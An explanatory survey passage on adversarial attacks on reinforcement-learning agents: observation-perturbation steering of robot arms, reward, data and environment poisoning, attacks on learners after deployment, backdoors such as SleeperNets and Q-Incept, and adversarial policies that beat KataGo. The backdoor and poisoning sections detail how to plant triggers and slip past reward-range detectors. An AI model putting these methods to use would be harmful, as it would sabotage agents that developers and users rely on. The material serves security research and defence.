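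Their theorem applies to any divergence that can be written as

D(π∘ν, π†) = max over d of { E[g(d)] under π∘ν − E[f(d)] under π† }

Here d is a discriminator, which assigns a number to each step (s, a, s′), and f and g are fixed functions. Many imitation-learning methods use divergences of this form. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Take the discriminator d* that achieves the maximum. With d* held fixed, the attack affects only the first expectation, because the second depends on the demonstrations.
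2. Making E[g(d*)] as small as possible is the same as making E[−g(d*)] as large as possible. The attacker can therefore use −g(d*) as a reward for each step.
3. To maximise that reward, the attacker solves the same decision process that SA-RL uses to lower a victim's return, with −g(d*) as the reward. A large penalty rules out any ŝ outside B(s).

The victim's network appears only in the transition probabilities, which the attacker can sample from by running the victim and watching what happens. The attacker can therefore train the attack with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

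If the attacker can't see which action the victim took, the reward for a step is an average over the actions that could have led from s to s′. Each action's weight is its probability of having done so:

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = −[ Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a) g(d*(s, a, s′)) ] / [ Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a) ]

For a fixed d*, the attacks with the lowest divergence are among those with the highest reward, but other attacks can earn the same reward. This is because no fixed reward can single out a target such as passing the shop on exactly half of all trips. Yamabe and colleagues state that the lowest-divergence attacks are exactly the highest-reward attacks, which is slightly too strong in this case.

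In practice the attacker avoids this by retraining the discriminator as the attack changes. With GAIL, a well-known imitation-learning method that Yamabe and colleagues use as their example, the loop works as follows:

1. The attacker records demonstrations of the target behaviour.
2. The attacker runs the victim with the current false observations and records the result.
3. The discriminator D learns to output a number near 1 for steps by the attacked victim and near 0 for steps from the demonstrations.
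4. Each of the victim's steps earns the attacker −log D. A step that is obviously the victim's, with D = 0.9, earns about 0.11, while one that passes for a demonstration, with D = 0.1, earns about 2.30.
5. The attacker's network updates to earn more reward, and the loop returns to step 2.

The discriminator compares states and actions when the attacker has black-box access. With no-box access, it compares pairs of successive states, (s, s′), so the attacker doesn't need to see the victim's actions. The experiments use two newer methods related to GAIL, one for each level of access.

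### Making robot arms do the opposite job

The main tests pair opposite tasks for a simulated robot arm, taken from a set called Meta-World. The agent controlling the arm observes 39 numbers and outputs 4. Yamabe and colleagues standardised the observations and set ε to 0.3, so the attacker could shift each reading by up to 0.3 standard deviations. For each task, BIA learned from 20 demonstration episodes by a policy fully trained on that task.

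They compared BIA with random noise and with an attack that uses projected gradient descent at each step to search for the false observation that brings the victim's action closest to the target policy's. This attack has white-box access to the victim and has access to the target policy throughout. They also ran SA-RL, this time with the attacker's reward function to maximise.

The table gives success rates over 50 episodes. The last column shows black-box BIA's reward on the attacker's task as a share of the target policy's reward.

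| Attacker's task | Random noise | Step-by-step | SA-RL | BIA, black-box | BIA, no-box | BIA's share of target reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 0% | 8% | 100% | 72% | 74% | 87% |
| Open window | 0% | 8% | 6% | 12% | 6% | 13% |
| Close drawer | 22% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Close faucet | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% | 60% | 70% |
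| Open faucet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% | 67% |
| Press handle | 2% | 16% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 102% |
| Pull handle | 0% | 6% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Lock door | 0% | 4% | 46% | 50% | 42% | 53% |
| Unlock door | 0% | 0% | 68% | 64% | 62% | 71% |

In the window-closing task, black-box BIA scored 3,962 points, compared with 947 for random noise, 1,666 for the step-by-step attack and 4,543 for the target policy. It did much worse in the window-opening task, scoring 566 out of a possible 4,508, barely more than the step-by-step attack's 515 and not far above random noise's 322.

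Averaged over the ten tasks, black-box BIA and SA-RL both succeeded 58% of the time, no-box BIA 55%, the step-by-step attack 11% and random noise 2%. Demonstrations were therefore about as useful to the attacker as the reward function, and seeing the victim's actions made little difference. Yamabe and colleagues say seeing the actions added little because Meta-World has no randomness in its transitions, so the next state largely reveals the action. No-box attacks might do worse in an environment with random transitions.

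Reward alone can be misleading. BIA earned 67% of the target policy's reward on opening the faucet but succeeded in only 12% of episodes. On locking the door, it earned 53% and succeeded half the time. The arm evidently collects a good deal of reward for partial progress. Yamabe and colleagues list locking the door among the three tasks where all attacks did poorly, but opening the faucet was much harder by success rate.

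BIA needs few demonstrations. Its results hardly changed with four demonstration episodes instead of 20, though they got worse with only one. Training BIA took about six hours on a single high-end graphics processor, compared with 4.3 hours for SA-RL. The step-by-step attack needs no training but took 37 seconds per episode to compute false observations.

The attack is more delicate than it appears from these figures, because it works badly if the discriminator and the attacker's network learn at mismatched speeds. Yamabe and colleagues tuned the settings and kept the models that earned the most reward on the attacker's task. An attacker with only demonstrations wouldn't know that reward, but could watch whether the window closed.

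### Why matching each step isn't enough

The step-by-step attack failed on most tasks despite having the most access. Yamabe and colleagues found that in many states it couldn't bring the victim's action close to the target action. When an attacker can't force the target action, the closest action it can force may lead to a state that doesn't help the attacker.

Suppose the direct road goes straight ahead from the fork, the shop road leaves at 30 degrees to the left, and a lane leaves at 70 degrees to the left and joins the shop road later. The attacker can get the courier to take the direct road or the lane, but not the shop road. An attacker who plans one step at a time chooses the direct road, because it is 30 degrees off the shop road and the lane is 40 degrees off, and the courier never passes the shop. An attacker who considers the whole trip chooses the lane because it leads back to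 the shop road.

BIA can make the second choice because its reward covers the whole episode. The attacker may be unable to make the agent match π† exactly but still be able to get the result they want. In the handle-pulling task, for example, BIA succeeded every time, while the step-by-step attack succeeded 6% of the time with the same budget.

The comparison probably overstates the value of planning somewhat. The step-by-step attack took 30 gradient steps of ε/30 each, so it could reach the edge of the permitted range only if nearly every step pointed the same way. Larger steps might have made it stronger. But Yamabe and colleagues also tried budgets up to ε = 10, and in some tasks the attack still did worse than BIA with ε = 0.3, so step size probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

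### Why some targets are out of reach

Yamabe and colleagues argue that the failures on opening the window and the drawer occur because the victim's usual states and actions differ so much from the target policy's that control becomes extremely difficult. They don't measure this difference.

The basic argument follows from the triangle inequality. At any state, using total variation as the distance,

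TV(π∘ν, π†) ≥ TV(π, π†) − TV(π, π∘ν)

The remaining gap is at least the original gap minus how far the attack can move the victim. Suppose the courier normally takes the shop road 10% of the time and the direct road 90%, while π† always takes the shop road, so the original gap is 0.9. If no permitted reading can shift the courier's action probabilities by more than 0.3, a gap of at least 0.6 remains.

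Distance between the policies can't be the whole explanation, though. Black-box BIA made an arm trained to open a window close it in 72% of episodes, but an arm trained to close the window opened it in only 12% under the same attack. The two tests appear to use the same pair of trained policies with the roles swapped, because the unattacked victim in each test has the same reported score as the target policy in the other. A symmetric distance would be the same in both tests, so the difference must come at least partly from something that depends on direction, such as which actions each network can produce when its observations are slightly wrong, or the position from which each test starts.

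The same is true of the courier at the beginning of this section. The attacker can move it as far as possible from its normal behaviour, from the direct road to the ditch, and still can't move it towards the shop.

Other experiments by Yamabe and colleagues fit the idea that an agent is easier to steer toward a policy close to its own. They limited the training of three simulated walking and running robots, then tried to make them move like fully trained ones. This is a smaller change than making a robot do the opposite task, since both policies move in the same direction. It models an attacker who makes a car drive faster than its developers intended. BIA raised the return of a four-legged robot called Ant from 3,027 to 4,423, close to the target policy's 4,574. Even the step-by-step attack reached 3,975.

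BIA sometimes did worse here than SA-RL, which reached 4,681 with Ant. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that BIA makes the robot less stable because it keeps altering the observations to copy the target's exact movements, even when the robot is already moving the right way. If so, imitation is a disadvantage for an attacker who only wants the robot to run fast.

They also varied the quality of the target policy in the window tasks. For closing the window, targets that scored 803, 3,389 and 4,543 led the victim to score 777, 3,298 and 3,962 under attack, so it followed each target fairly well. For opening the window, targets that scored 461, 2,076 and 4,508 led to scores of 358, 585 and 566. The attacker could get the victim to imitate a target that was bad at opening windows, but using a better target hardly raised the victim's score.

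The starting position also seems to matter. With a small budget, scores for closing the window or the drawer varied widely because some episodes succeeded completely and others failed. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that certain starting positions require actions the victim rarely takes.

When an attack fails, it's still hard to tell whether the target is infeasible or the search missed a way to reach it. Every attack had a success rate of zero at opening the drawer, including SA-RL with the attacker's reward function and PA-AD with white-box access. The step-by-step attack did no better on this task even with a budget of ten standard deviations per reading. These results make it plausible that the target is infeasible at the normal budget, but they don't prove it, because each attack searches only part of the space of false observations.

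In a small grid world, by contrast, the search clearly limited the attack. The victim had to reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid, and the attackers tried to raise its reward from a deliberately low level to the target policy's 0.96. Black-box BIA raised the reward from 0.44 to 0.94 when the victim observed coordinates, but only from 0.37 to 0.48 when it observed colour images. PA-AD reached 0.92 with white-box access and the same image budget. False images that would steer the victim therefore existed, but BIA couldn't find them when it had to choose a value for every pixel.

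## How can an attacker corrupt what an agent learns?

An attacker who changes a finished agent's observations can only make it take actions that its network already produces for some false input. An attacker who interferes with training doesn't have this limit, because the victim's own learning algorithm fits the policy to whatever data it receives. No attack on the trained drawer-closing robot arm could make it open the drawer, but the arm would presumably have learned to open it if someone had rewarded it for doing so during training. The main obstacle is how much of the rewards, data or environment the attacker has to change before the victim learns the wrong thing.

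### The cheapest way to install a policy

Suppose the attacker can rewrite the courier's training rewards and wants it to learn a target policy π†. Write R for the original rewards, R′ for the altered ones and a† for the road that π† takes at the fork. The attacker's problem is:

minimise Σₐ |R′(a) − R(a)|, subject to R′(a†) ≥ R′(a) + ε for every other action a

Here ε is a margin, not the limit on false observations. Without a margin, a† might only tie with another road, and the courier could choose either.

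The direct road's reward is 10 and the shop road's is 9, so the shop owner has to change the rewards by a total of 1 + ε to put the shop road ahead by ε. The owner can raise the shop road's reward to 10 + ε, lower the direct road's to 9 − ε, or do some of each.

Suppose an attacker wants the courier to choose the ditch, which has a reward of 0, over the better road, which has a reward of 10. The smallest change that works is raising the ditch's reward to 10 + ε. Lowering the rewards for both roads to −ε would take a total change of 19 + 2ε.

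| Policy to install | Lowest cost | Cost if ε = 0.5 | True return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop road | 1 + ε | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ditch | 10 + ε | 10.5 | 10 |

In this one-choice task, the change an attacker must make always equals the return the victim will lose plus the margin, so the less harmful attack needs a smaller change. With a budget of 5, an attacker can teach the victim to take the shop road but not the ditch. In the Atari experiments on false frames, by contrast, the less harmful attack, forcing a strong policy, took a larger perturbation than ruining the score.

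In longer tasks, the amount an attacker must change the rewards no longer exactly matches the harm done, because changing the reward in one state can affect the value of many others. But it still generally takes smaller changes to make a learner adopt a policy that is nearly as good as its best one than a much worse policy.

Reward poisoning can also make training look more successful than it is. If the shop owner raises the shop road's reward to 10.5, the average reward in the training log rises from 10 to 10.5, while the true return falls to 9.

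### Poisoning stored data

In batch learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past steps. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) treats an attack on such a learner as a convex optimisation problem. In a convex problem, any solution that small changes can't improve is also the best overall, so standard software can find the smallest change to the record that achieves the attacker's goal. The courier's problem is convex too. In the paper's experiments, small changes to the record forced the learner to adopt the target policy.

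*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* points out that poisoning is easier when the attacker has all the data at once. An attacker who poisons a live learner has to alter each reward as it arrives, without knowing what the learner will do next.

### Poisoning a learner as it learns

The 2020 paper on adaptive attacks studies a victim that uses Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, the victim updates one entry:

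Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and δ is the attacker's change to the reward, which can be at most Δ in either direction. The attacker sees the victim's whole table and knows how the environment works. It wants the table to disagree with π† on as few steps as possible. It can leave some states out of π† if it doesn't care what the victim does there.

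Some attacks are too weak to work however long they last. Rewards that are wrong by at most Δ at every step can shift a Q-value by at most

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − γ)

The attacker can push one action's value up by this much and another's down by the same amount, so it can change the gap between them by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If the true gap g is larger than that, the better action stays ahead. An attack therefore can't install π† when

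Δ < (1 − γ) g / 2

where g is the largest gap that the attacker has to overcome in any state. If Δ is below the same expression for the *smallest* gap between the best and second-best actions in any state, the victim eventually learns the optimal policy despite the attack.

Conversely, the paper constructs an attack that works whenever Δ > (1 + γ) g / 2. For the courier, nothing follows the choice at the fork, so γ can be set to 0 and both thresholds become g/2, which is 0.5 for the shop road and 5 for the ditch.

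In longer tasks the two thresholds can be far apart. With γ = 0.9, the upper one is 19 times the lower. The paper's main example is a row of five squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end and a penalty of 0.1 per move. The attacker wants the agent to push against the wall whenever it is in the leftmost square. The attack is impossible if Δ is below 0.0069 and possible if it is above 0.132. The theory does not settle whether attacks between those values can succeed, but attacks at Δ = 0.1 did.

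As a defence, the paper suggests designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. This helps only if the limit on the attacker's changes stays the same. Multiplying every reward by ten achieves nothing if the attacker can then make changes ten times as large.

### Why it helps to watch the learner

The attack behind the upper threshold is non-adaptive, meaning it changes the reward for a given step in the same way every time, whatever the victim has learned so far. This can be slow because the attacker has to wait for the victim to explore the relevant states by chance. In the worst case, the wait grows exponentially with the number of states.

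An adaptive attacker can speed this up by using the victim's current Q-table. The paper's Fast Adaptive Attack starts with the target state farthest from the victim's usual starting point. It rewards the victim for moving towards that state, then adjusts the rewards there until the victim prefers the target action. It repeats this for the next target state, taking care not to undo its earlier progress.

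On the five-square row, the victim's table did not match the target for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps under the non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2. The adaptive attack with Δ = 1 reduced this to about 30 steps, and refining it with deep reinforcement learning reduced it to 13. Little of this difference comes from the larger Δ, since the best non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly as Δ grew. On rows of 3 to 12 squares, the number of mismatched steps grew roughly exponentially with length under non-adaptive attacks and linearly under adaptive ones.

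However, the advantage depends on large changes to the reward. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. A change of 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal and ten times the penalty for a move, so anyone checking the rewards would probably notice it.

The theoretical speed-up also requires that there be few target states. Each additional target state multiplies part of the bound by the number of actions divided by the victim's exploration rate, which is a factor of 20 with two actions and 10% exploration. The attack is therefore much better suited to changing what an agent does in a few states than to replacing its whole policy.

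### Poisoning the environment

The attacker can also change what actions lead to during training, without altering the reward function. Suppose the attacker blocks the direct road on a fraction p of the courier's training trips, and the courier ends up in the ditch each time. The direct road's average reward falls to 10(1 − p). The attacker needs p = 0.15 to bring that average 0.5 below the shop road's 9. After training, the attacker can remove the roadblocks and the courier will still take the shop road.

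An attacker can't teach the agent to drive into the ditch just by blocking roads. Even if both roads always ended in the ditch, all three choices would earn 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the ditch. The attacker would also need to make driving towards the ditch lead somewhere better.

Rakhsha and colleagues analyse reward and dynamics poisoning both offline, where the victim plans in an environment the attacker has already altered, and online, where it learns from poisoned feedback as it acts. An extended version of this work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), gives lower and upper bounds on the attack's cost and concludes that an attacker can easily teach the victim any target policy "under mild conditions".

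These attacks usually assume that the attacker knows the environment or the learning algorithm. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, drop both assumptions. Their attacker can adjust a few settings of the training environment, such as gravity or the friction of a surface, and can watch the victim's states and actions. The attack then works in rounds:

1. The victim trains for some episodes, and the attacker records what it does.
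2. A neural network compresses the recording into a short list of numbers, z, that describes both the victim's policy and the environment's dynamics. This network learns alongside two others, which use z to predict the victim's next action and the next state.
3. The same network compresses a recording of the desired behaviour into another list, z*.
4. The attacker adjusts the environment to bring z closer to z*, while paying a penalty for moving the settings away from their original values.

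Xu and colleagues report that their attack performed about as well on a grid-world navigation task as an earlier attack with full knowledge, and also worked on a deep reinforcement learning agent in a continuous control task. They assume that the victim doesn't suspect anything and keeps training normally while its environment changes. Attackers can also poison training through the behaviour of a second agent, as in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

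### Attacks that only spoil learning

An attacker can sometimes keep the victim's returns low just by preventing it from learning how its environment works, without installing any particular policy.

A different courier's developers know that one of two roads leads to the customer and the other into a ditch, but not which. The two possibilities are equally likely. Before training, the attacker tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, swaps left and right in everything the courier observes. Training now favours the left road half the time, whichever road actually leads to the customer. After deployment, the courier will earn an average of 5 instead of 10. The developers can't fix this by working out the attacker's method, because they still don't know how the coin landed.

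*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, from October 2025, generalises this idea using rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory. Let X be the true dynamics and Y the dynamics that the victim perceives in training. The attacker chooses the probability of showing each Y for each X so as to

minimise I(X; Y), subject to an expected cost of at most B

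The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. When it is zero, the victim can learn nothing about the true dynamics from training.

The paper then derives a lower bound on the victim's regret, which is the value it loses compared with a victim that knows X. Let Pₑ be the probability that the best possible guess at X, based on Y, is wrong. If every wrong policy loses more than some amount κ, then

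regret ≥ κ · Pₑ

A standard result called Fano's inequality shows that Pₑ can't be very small when Y carries little information and there are many possible X:

H(Pₑ) + Pₑ log |Ω| ≥ H(X) − I(X; Y)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and |Ω| is the number of possible dynamics. The paper uses "invincible" to mean that the bound holds for any policy the victim computes from Y, even if the victim knows exactly how the attacker chose the probabilities.

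In a small example with three states, three actions and two equally likely sets of dynamics, the attack made the victim lose 44.3% of the value it could otherwise have achieved. The paper also tests the attack on Q-learning in a grid world and on a deep Q-network that balances a pole on a cart.

The guarantee holds only if each possible X has a different best policy and every other policy does noticeably worse. If some cautious policy does nearly as well as the best one, κ is close to zero and so is the guaranteed loss. The victim must also start out uncertain, because at worst the attack leaves the developers with what they knew before training. If they were already 99% sure that the left road was right, they would be wrong only 1% of the time.

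The attacker must also control everything the victim learns from. One trusted sensor, a clean set of records or a single trip with uncorrupted feedback after deployment could reveal what the attacker is hiding. The theorem excludes these defences by assuming that Y is the victim's only evidence and that the victim doesn't learn from the true environment later.

That assumption looks doubtful in one of the paper's experiments. The attacker randomly relabels three states, but the paper describes the recorded rewards as unchanged. The three states give rewards of 1.0 to 1.3, 2.0 to 2.3 and 3.0 to 3.3, so a victim that knows the reward table could identify the true state from each reward and undo the relabelling, unless the attacker also disguised the rewards.

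Randomness is also less essential than the paper suggests, because an attacker can reduce I(X; Y) to zero by always showing the same false world. The paper argues that a victim can reverse a deterministic attack, which is true if each true world produces a different false one. With the costs used in the paper's three-state example, always showing the same false world has a cost of 0.75, compared with 0.875 for tossing a fair coin.

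### Poisoning an agent that learns after deployment

Sasnauskas and colleagues poison a deployed Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) through its record of past rewards. Before deployment, the DPT trains on many tasks, learning to predict the best action from the record. In a new task, it starts with an empty record and improves as the record fills.

The main experiment uses a five-armed bandit, a task in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of five options. Each option gives a random reward around its own fixed average, which lies between 0 and 1. The agent has 500 turns to find and use the best option. The attacker has a 0.4 probability of replacing each reward with a false one. In the simplest version of the attack, the false reward is the true reward plus a fixed amount, which can differ between options.

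Suppose the best option gives an average reward of 0.8 and the next best gives 0.5. If the attacker subtracts 1 from the best option's reward 40% of the times the agent chooses it, the average the agent observes falls to 0.4. An agent that compares options by their simple averages will switch to the worse option.

The attacker trains these changes to lower the agent's true return, with a penalty if they exceed a budget. The same method could presumably promote a chosen option instead, but Sasnauskas and colleagues don't test this.

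Their defence, AT-DPT, adds a stage of adversarial training before deployment. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays 200 sampled tasks at once, each with its own attacker falsifying rewards.
2. Each attacker updates its changes to lower the agent's true return.
3. The agent updates its parameters to predict the truly best action from the poisoned record. An oracle supplies the correct answer.
4. The cycle repeats, for 20 rounds in the main bandit experiment.

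The agent learns what poisoned records look like and how to act on them. The table shows regret over 500 choices. Lower is better, and choosing at random would give about 167. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit algorithm, and the trimmed method is designed to resist false rewards by discarding the highest and lowest rewards.

| Learner | No attack | Attacker trained against this type of learner | Random changes to rewards |
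|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Trimmed method | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training cut the regret under a trained attack by more than half and reduced performance only slightly when there was no attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it works because the agent has learned which tasks are plausible and can discount rewards that don't fit any of them. It didn't protect against random changes, under which AT-DPT did slightly worse than the other three.

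AT-DPT's performance also depended on the kind of attacker used in training. When the attacker could adapt to the agent's earlier choices, the version of AT-DPT trained against fixed changes had a regret of 88.1, close to the undefended DPT's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1, but raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

The results were similar in a grid world with two goals, where higher scores are better. Under attackers trained against each agent, AT-DPT scored 242 and DPT scored 144. Without an attack, AT-DPT scored 267 and DPT scored 307, so the defence lowered the score by about 13%.

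The need for an oracle is a practical weakness because developers often don't know the best action. When 30% of the training answers in the bandit task were the second-best option, AT-DPT's regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2, and its regret without an attack doubled to 25.9.

### Backdoors

A backdoor attack makes the victim behave normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears. For example, an attacker might tamper with the courier's training so that it takes the shop road when it sees a particular sticker on a signpost, and the direct road otherwise. The developers could test the courier for months without noticing the backdoor.

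*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) states this as two objectives. Here, tr(s) is state s with the trigger added, a† is the action the attacker wants, and π_b is the policy the victim learns under attack. V is the value in the original task, without triggers, and π is the policy the victim would have learned without the attack.

- Attack success: maximise the average over states of π_b(a† | tr(s))
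- Stealth: minimise the average over states of |V(s) under π_b − V(s) under π|

This is coercion with an unusual target policy, which behaves normally in ordinary states and takes a† in triggered ones. The attacker also wants to keep the victim's normal return high, because developers are more likely to deploy an agent that performs well.

Earlier attacks such as TrojDRL inserted the trigger into some training observations and gave the victim a fixed reward there, +c for taking a† and −c for anything else. This can fail if a† has bad consequences. Suppose a† ends the episode, while the alternative leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. With γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth 9. If c = 1, a† is worth 1 and the alternative is worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the victim ignores the trigger. The attacker needs c above 4.5, or above 49.5 if γ = 0.99.

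A large fixed bonus can also expose the attack. If the victim gets extra reward whenever it is in a triggered state, it may learn to take a longer route to collect more of it.

SleeperNets adjusts each false reward to the situation. In a triggered state, the victim receives

R′ = 1 − γV(s′) if it takes a†, and R′ = −γV(s′) otherwise

When the victim adds the discounted future value γV(s′), the two terms cancel. The victim therefore values a† at 1 and every other action at 0, whatever happens next. SleeperNets also corrects the reward on the preceding step so that the bonus doesn't make ordinary states look better or worse than they are.

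The attacker has to estimate V(s′), so it waits until an episode has finished and adds up the rewards that followed each step. It then chooses which steps to poison and edits the record before the victim learns from it. This requires access to the victim's training computer, which is a strong assumption.

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on six tasks, including video games, simulated driving and bitcoin trading. On every task, the victims took a† in 100% of triggered states and kept at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return. TrojDRL succeeded in 57.2% to 99.8% of triggered states, depending on the task, and another attack, BadRL, in 0.2% to 99.3%. The comparison used a version of TrojDRL that couldn't change the victim's actions and a version of BadRL with a hand-made trigger instead of an optimised one, so the full attacks might have done better.

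### Why limits on reward size matter

SleeperNets can require very large false rewards. In some tests on Highway Merge, a driving task, the reward constant was 40, while an agent's normal return for a whole episode is about 15. A developer could easily spot rewards this large. Many training programs would also remove them by accident, because they clip rewards to a narrow range to keep learning stable.

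A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024), requires every false reward to stay within the range of the real ones. Without this limit, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5 in the Atari game Q*bert, where real rewards lie between 0 and 1. A simple detector that flags any reward outside the real range would catch both attacks in this example, with no false alarms.

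With this limit, changing rewards isn't always enough. In the earlier example, the attacker can at most set the reward to 1 for a† and 0 for the alternative, but the alternative still leads to a future worth 9. Forcing the victim to take a† more often in training doesn't help either, because it only gives the victim more experience of the bad outcome.

The follow-up attack, Q-Incept, also changes the victim's recorded actions. Suppose the courier took the direct road and earned a good return. The attacker adds the sticker to the stored observation and changes the stored action to "shop road". The courier then learns from a false record in which it saw the sticker, took the shop road and earned a good return. In the paper's illustration, the attacker replaces "forward" with "turn right", and the trained car turns off the road when it sees the trigger.

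The table applies each method to the example with γ = 0.9:

| Method | Apparent value of a† | Apparent value of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewards of ±1 | 1 | 8 |
| SleeperNets, no limit | 1 | 0 |
| SleeperNets, rewards limited to 0–1 | 1 | 9 |
| Inception, rewards limited to 0–1 | 10 | 9 |

To choose which steps to poison, Q-Incept trains its own deep Q-network on the victim's ordinary experience and estimates how good each recorded action was. It relabels good actions as a† and gives them the highest reward seen so far. It leaves bad actions unchanged but gives them the lowest reward, so the victim associates ignoring the trigger with poor results.

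Rathbun and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this attack makes a† the best action in every triggered state and leaves the best policy for ordinary states unchanged. Q-Incept only approximates the ideal version, since it has to estimate which actions were good. The table gives its success rates with limited rewards, at the higher of the two poisoning rates tested for each task:

| Task | Share of steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
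|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Network defence (CAGE-2) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

SleeperNets succeeded in 100% of triggered states on Q*bert and Highway Merge when its rewards were unlimited. Limiting rewards therefore helps defend against attacks that rely on large ones, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can also edit recorded actions. Without these edits, Q-Incept's success rate on the network-defence task stayed below 5%.

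Q-Incept was less reliable when it poisoned fewer steps. When it poisoned 0.1% of steps in Pacman, its success rate averaged 60.1%, with a standard deviation of 46.1 points across runs. Its stealth also varied. At the 0.3% rate, its Pacman victims averaged 583 points in ordinary play, compared with 666 under SleeperNets and 671 under TrojDRL.

These attacks install a single action, so a high success rate doesn't necessarily give the attacker much control over what happens. In Breakout, a† is to do nothing, which the player can often do for several steps without consequence. Rathbun and colleagues think this explains why Breakout was so easy to poison. In Highway Merge, a† is to merge right, which eventually makes the car crash and ends the episode. The task also has no negative rewards that the attacker could use as penalties. As at the courier's fork, an action that harms the victim little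 is easier to install than one that harms it a lot.

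## When is another agent's play an attack?

An attacker can target the courier by driving another vehicle on the same road, without tampering with the courier's sensors, rewards or training data. The courier's camera might accurately show a van parked at an odd angle, and that image might make the network steer into the ditch. The van is following an adversarial policy, one trained to harm or steer a victim by acting in an environment they share.

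The attacker can train this policy much as in SA-RL, by treating the fixed victim as part of the environment. But the van acts in the world instead of falsifying observations as the SA-RL attacker does, so the victim only sees things that really happened. The van can hide a signpost from the courier's camera, for example, but it can't brighten every pixel by 0.001.

### Winning without standing up

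*Adversarial Policies* tested this on simulated robots that play two-player games. The victims had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents, a method called self-play. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker falls to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner falls over too, without being touched.

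To find out why, the researchers "masked" the runner by replacing its readings of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won:

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

The runner does worse when it can't see a normal blocker, as you'd expect. But when it can't see the adversarial one, it is almost certain to win, so the adversary must be winning through what the runner sees. Against the adversary, the runner does worse with more information, which an ideal reasoner would never expect to do.

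The researchers also recorded the victims' activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes when choosing an action. They fitted a statistical model to activations from games against a normal opponent, then measured how likely activations from games against other opponents were under that model. Adversarial opponents produced the least likely activations. Opponents that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely, but won less than 1% of games against the runner. The adversary must therefore have found particular poses that make the runner fall, since unusual activations alone are not enough.

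The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where the adversary loses if it falls over. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than the best normal opponents did. The adversary also did poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. The paper suggests this is because fewer numbers describe the opponent's position (15 instead of 24), though a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to unbalance.

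Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and got a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which is much closer to ordinary blocking.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots weren't especially good at their games, and a stronger victim might be harder to fool. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, which researchers measure in "visits" per move.

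The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their adversary searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. It tricked KataGo into ending the game by passing while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing couldn't change the result, and then trained a second adversary.

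That attack gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where a single move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

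Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

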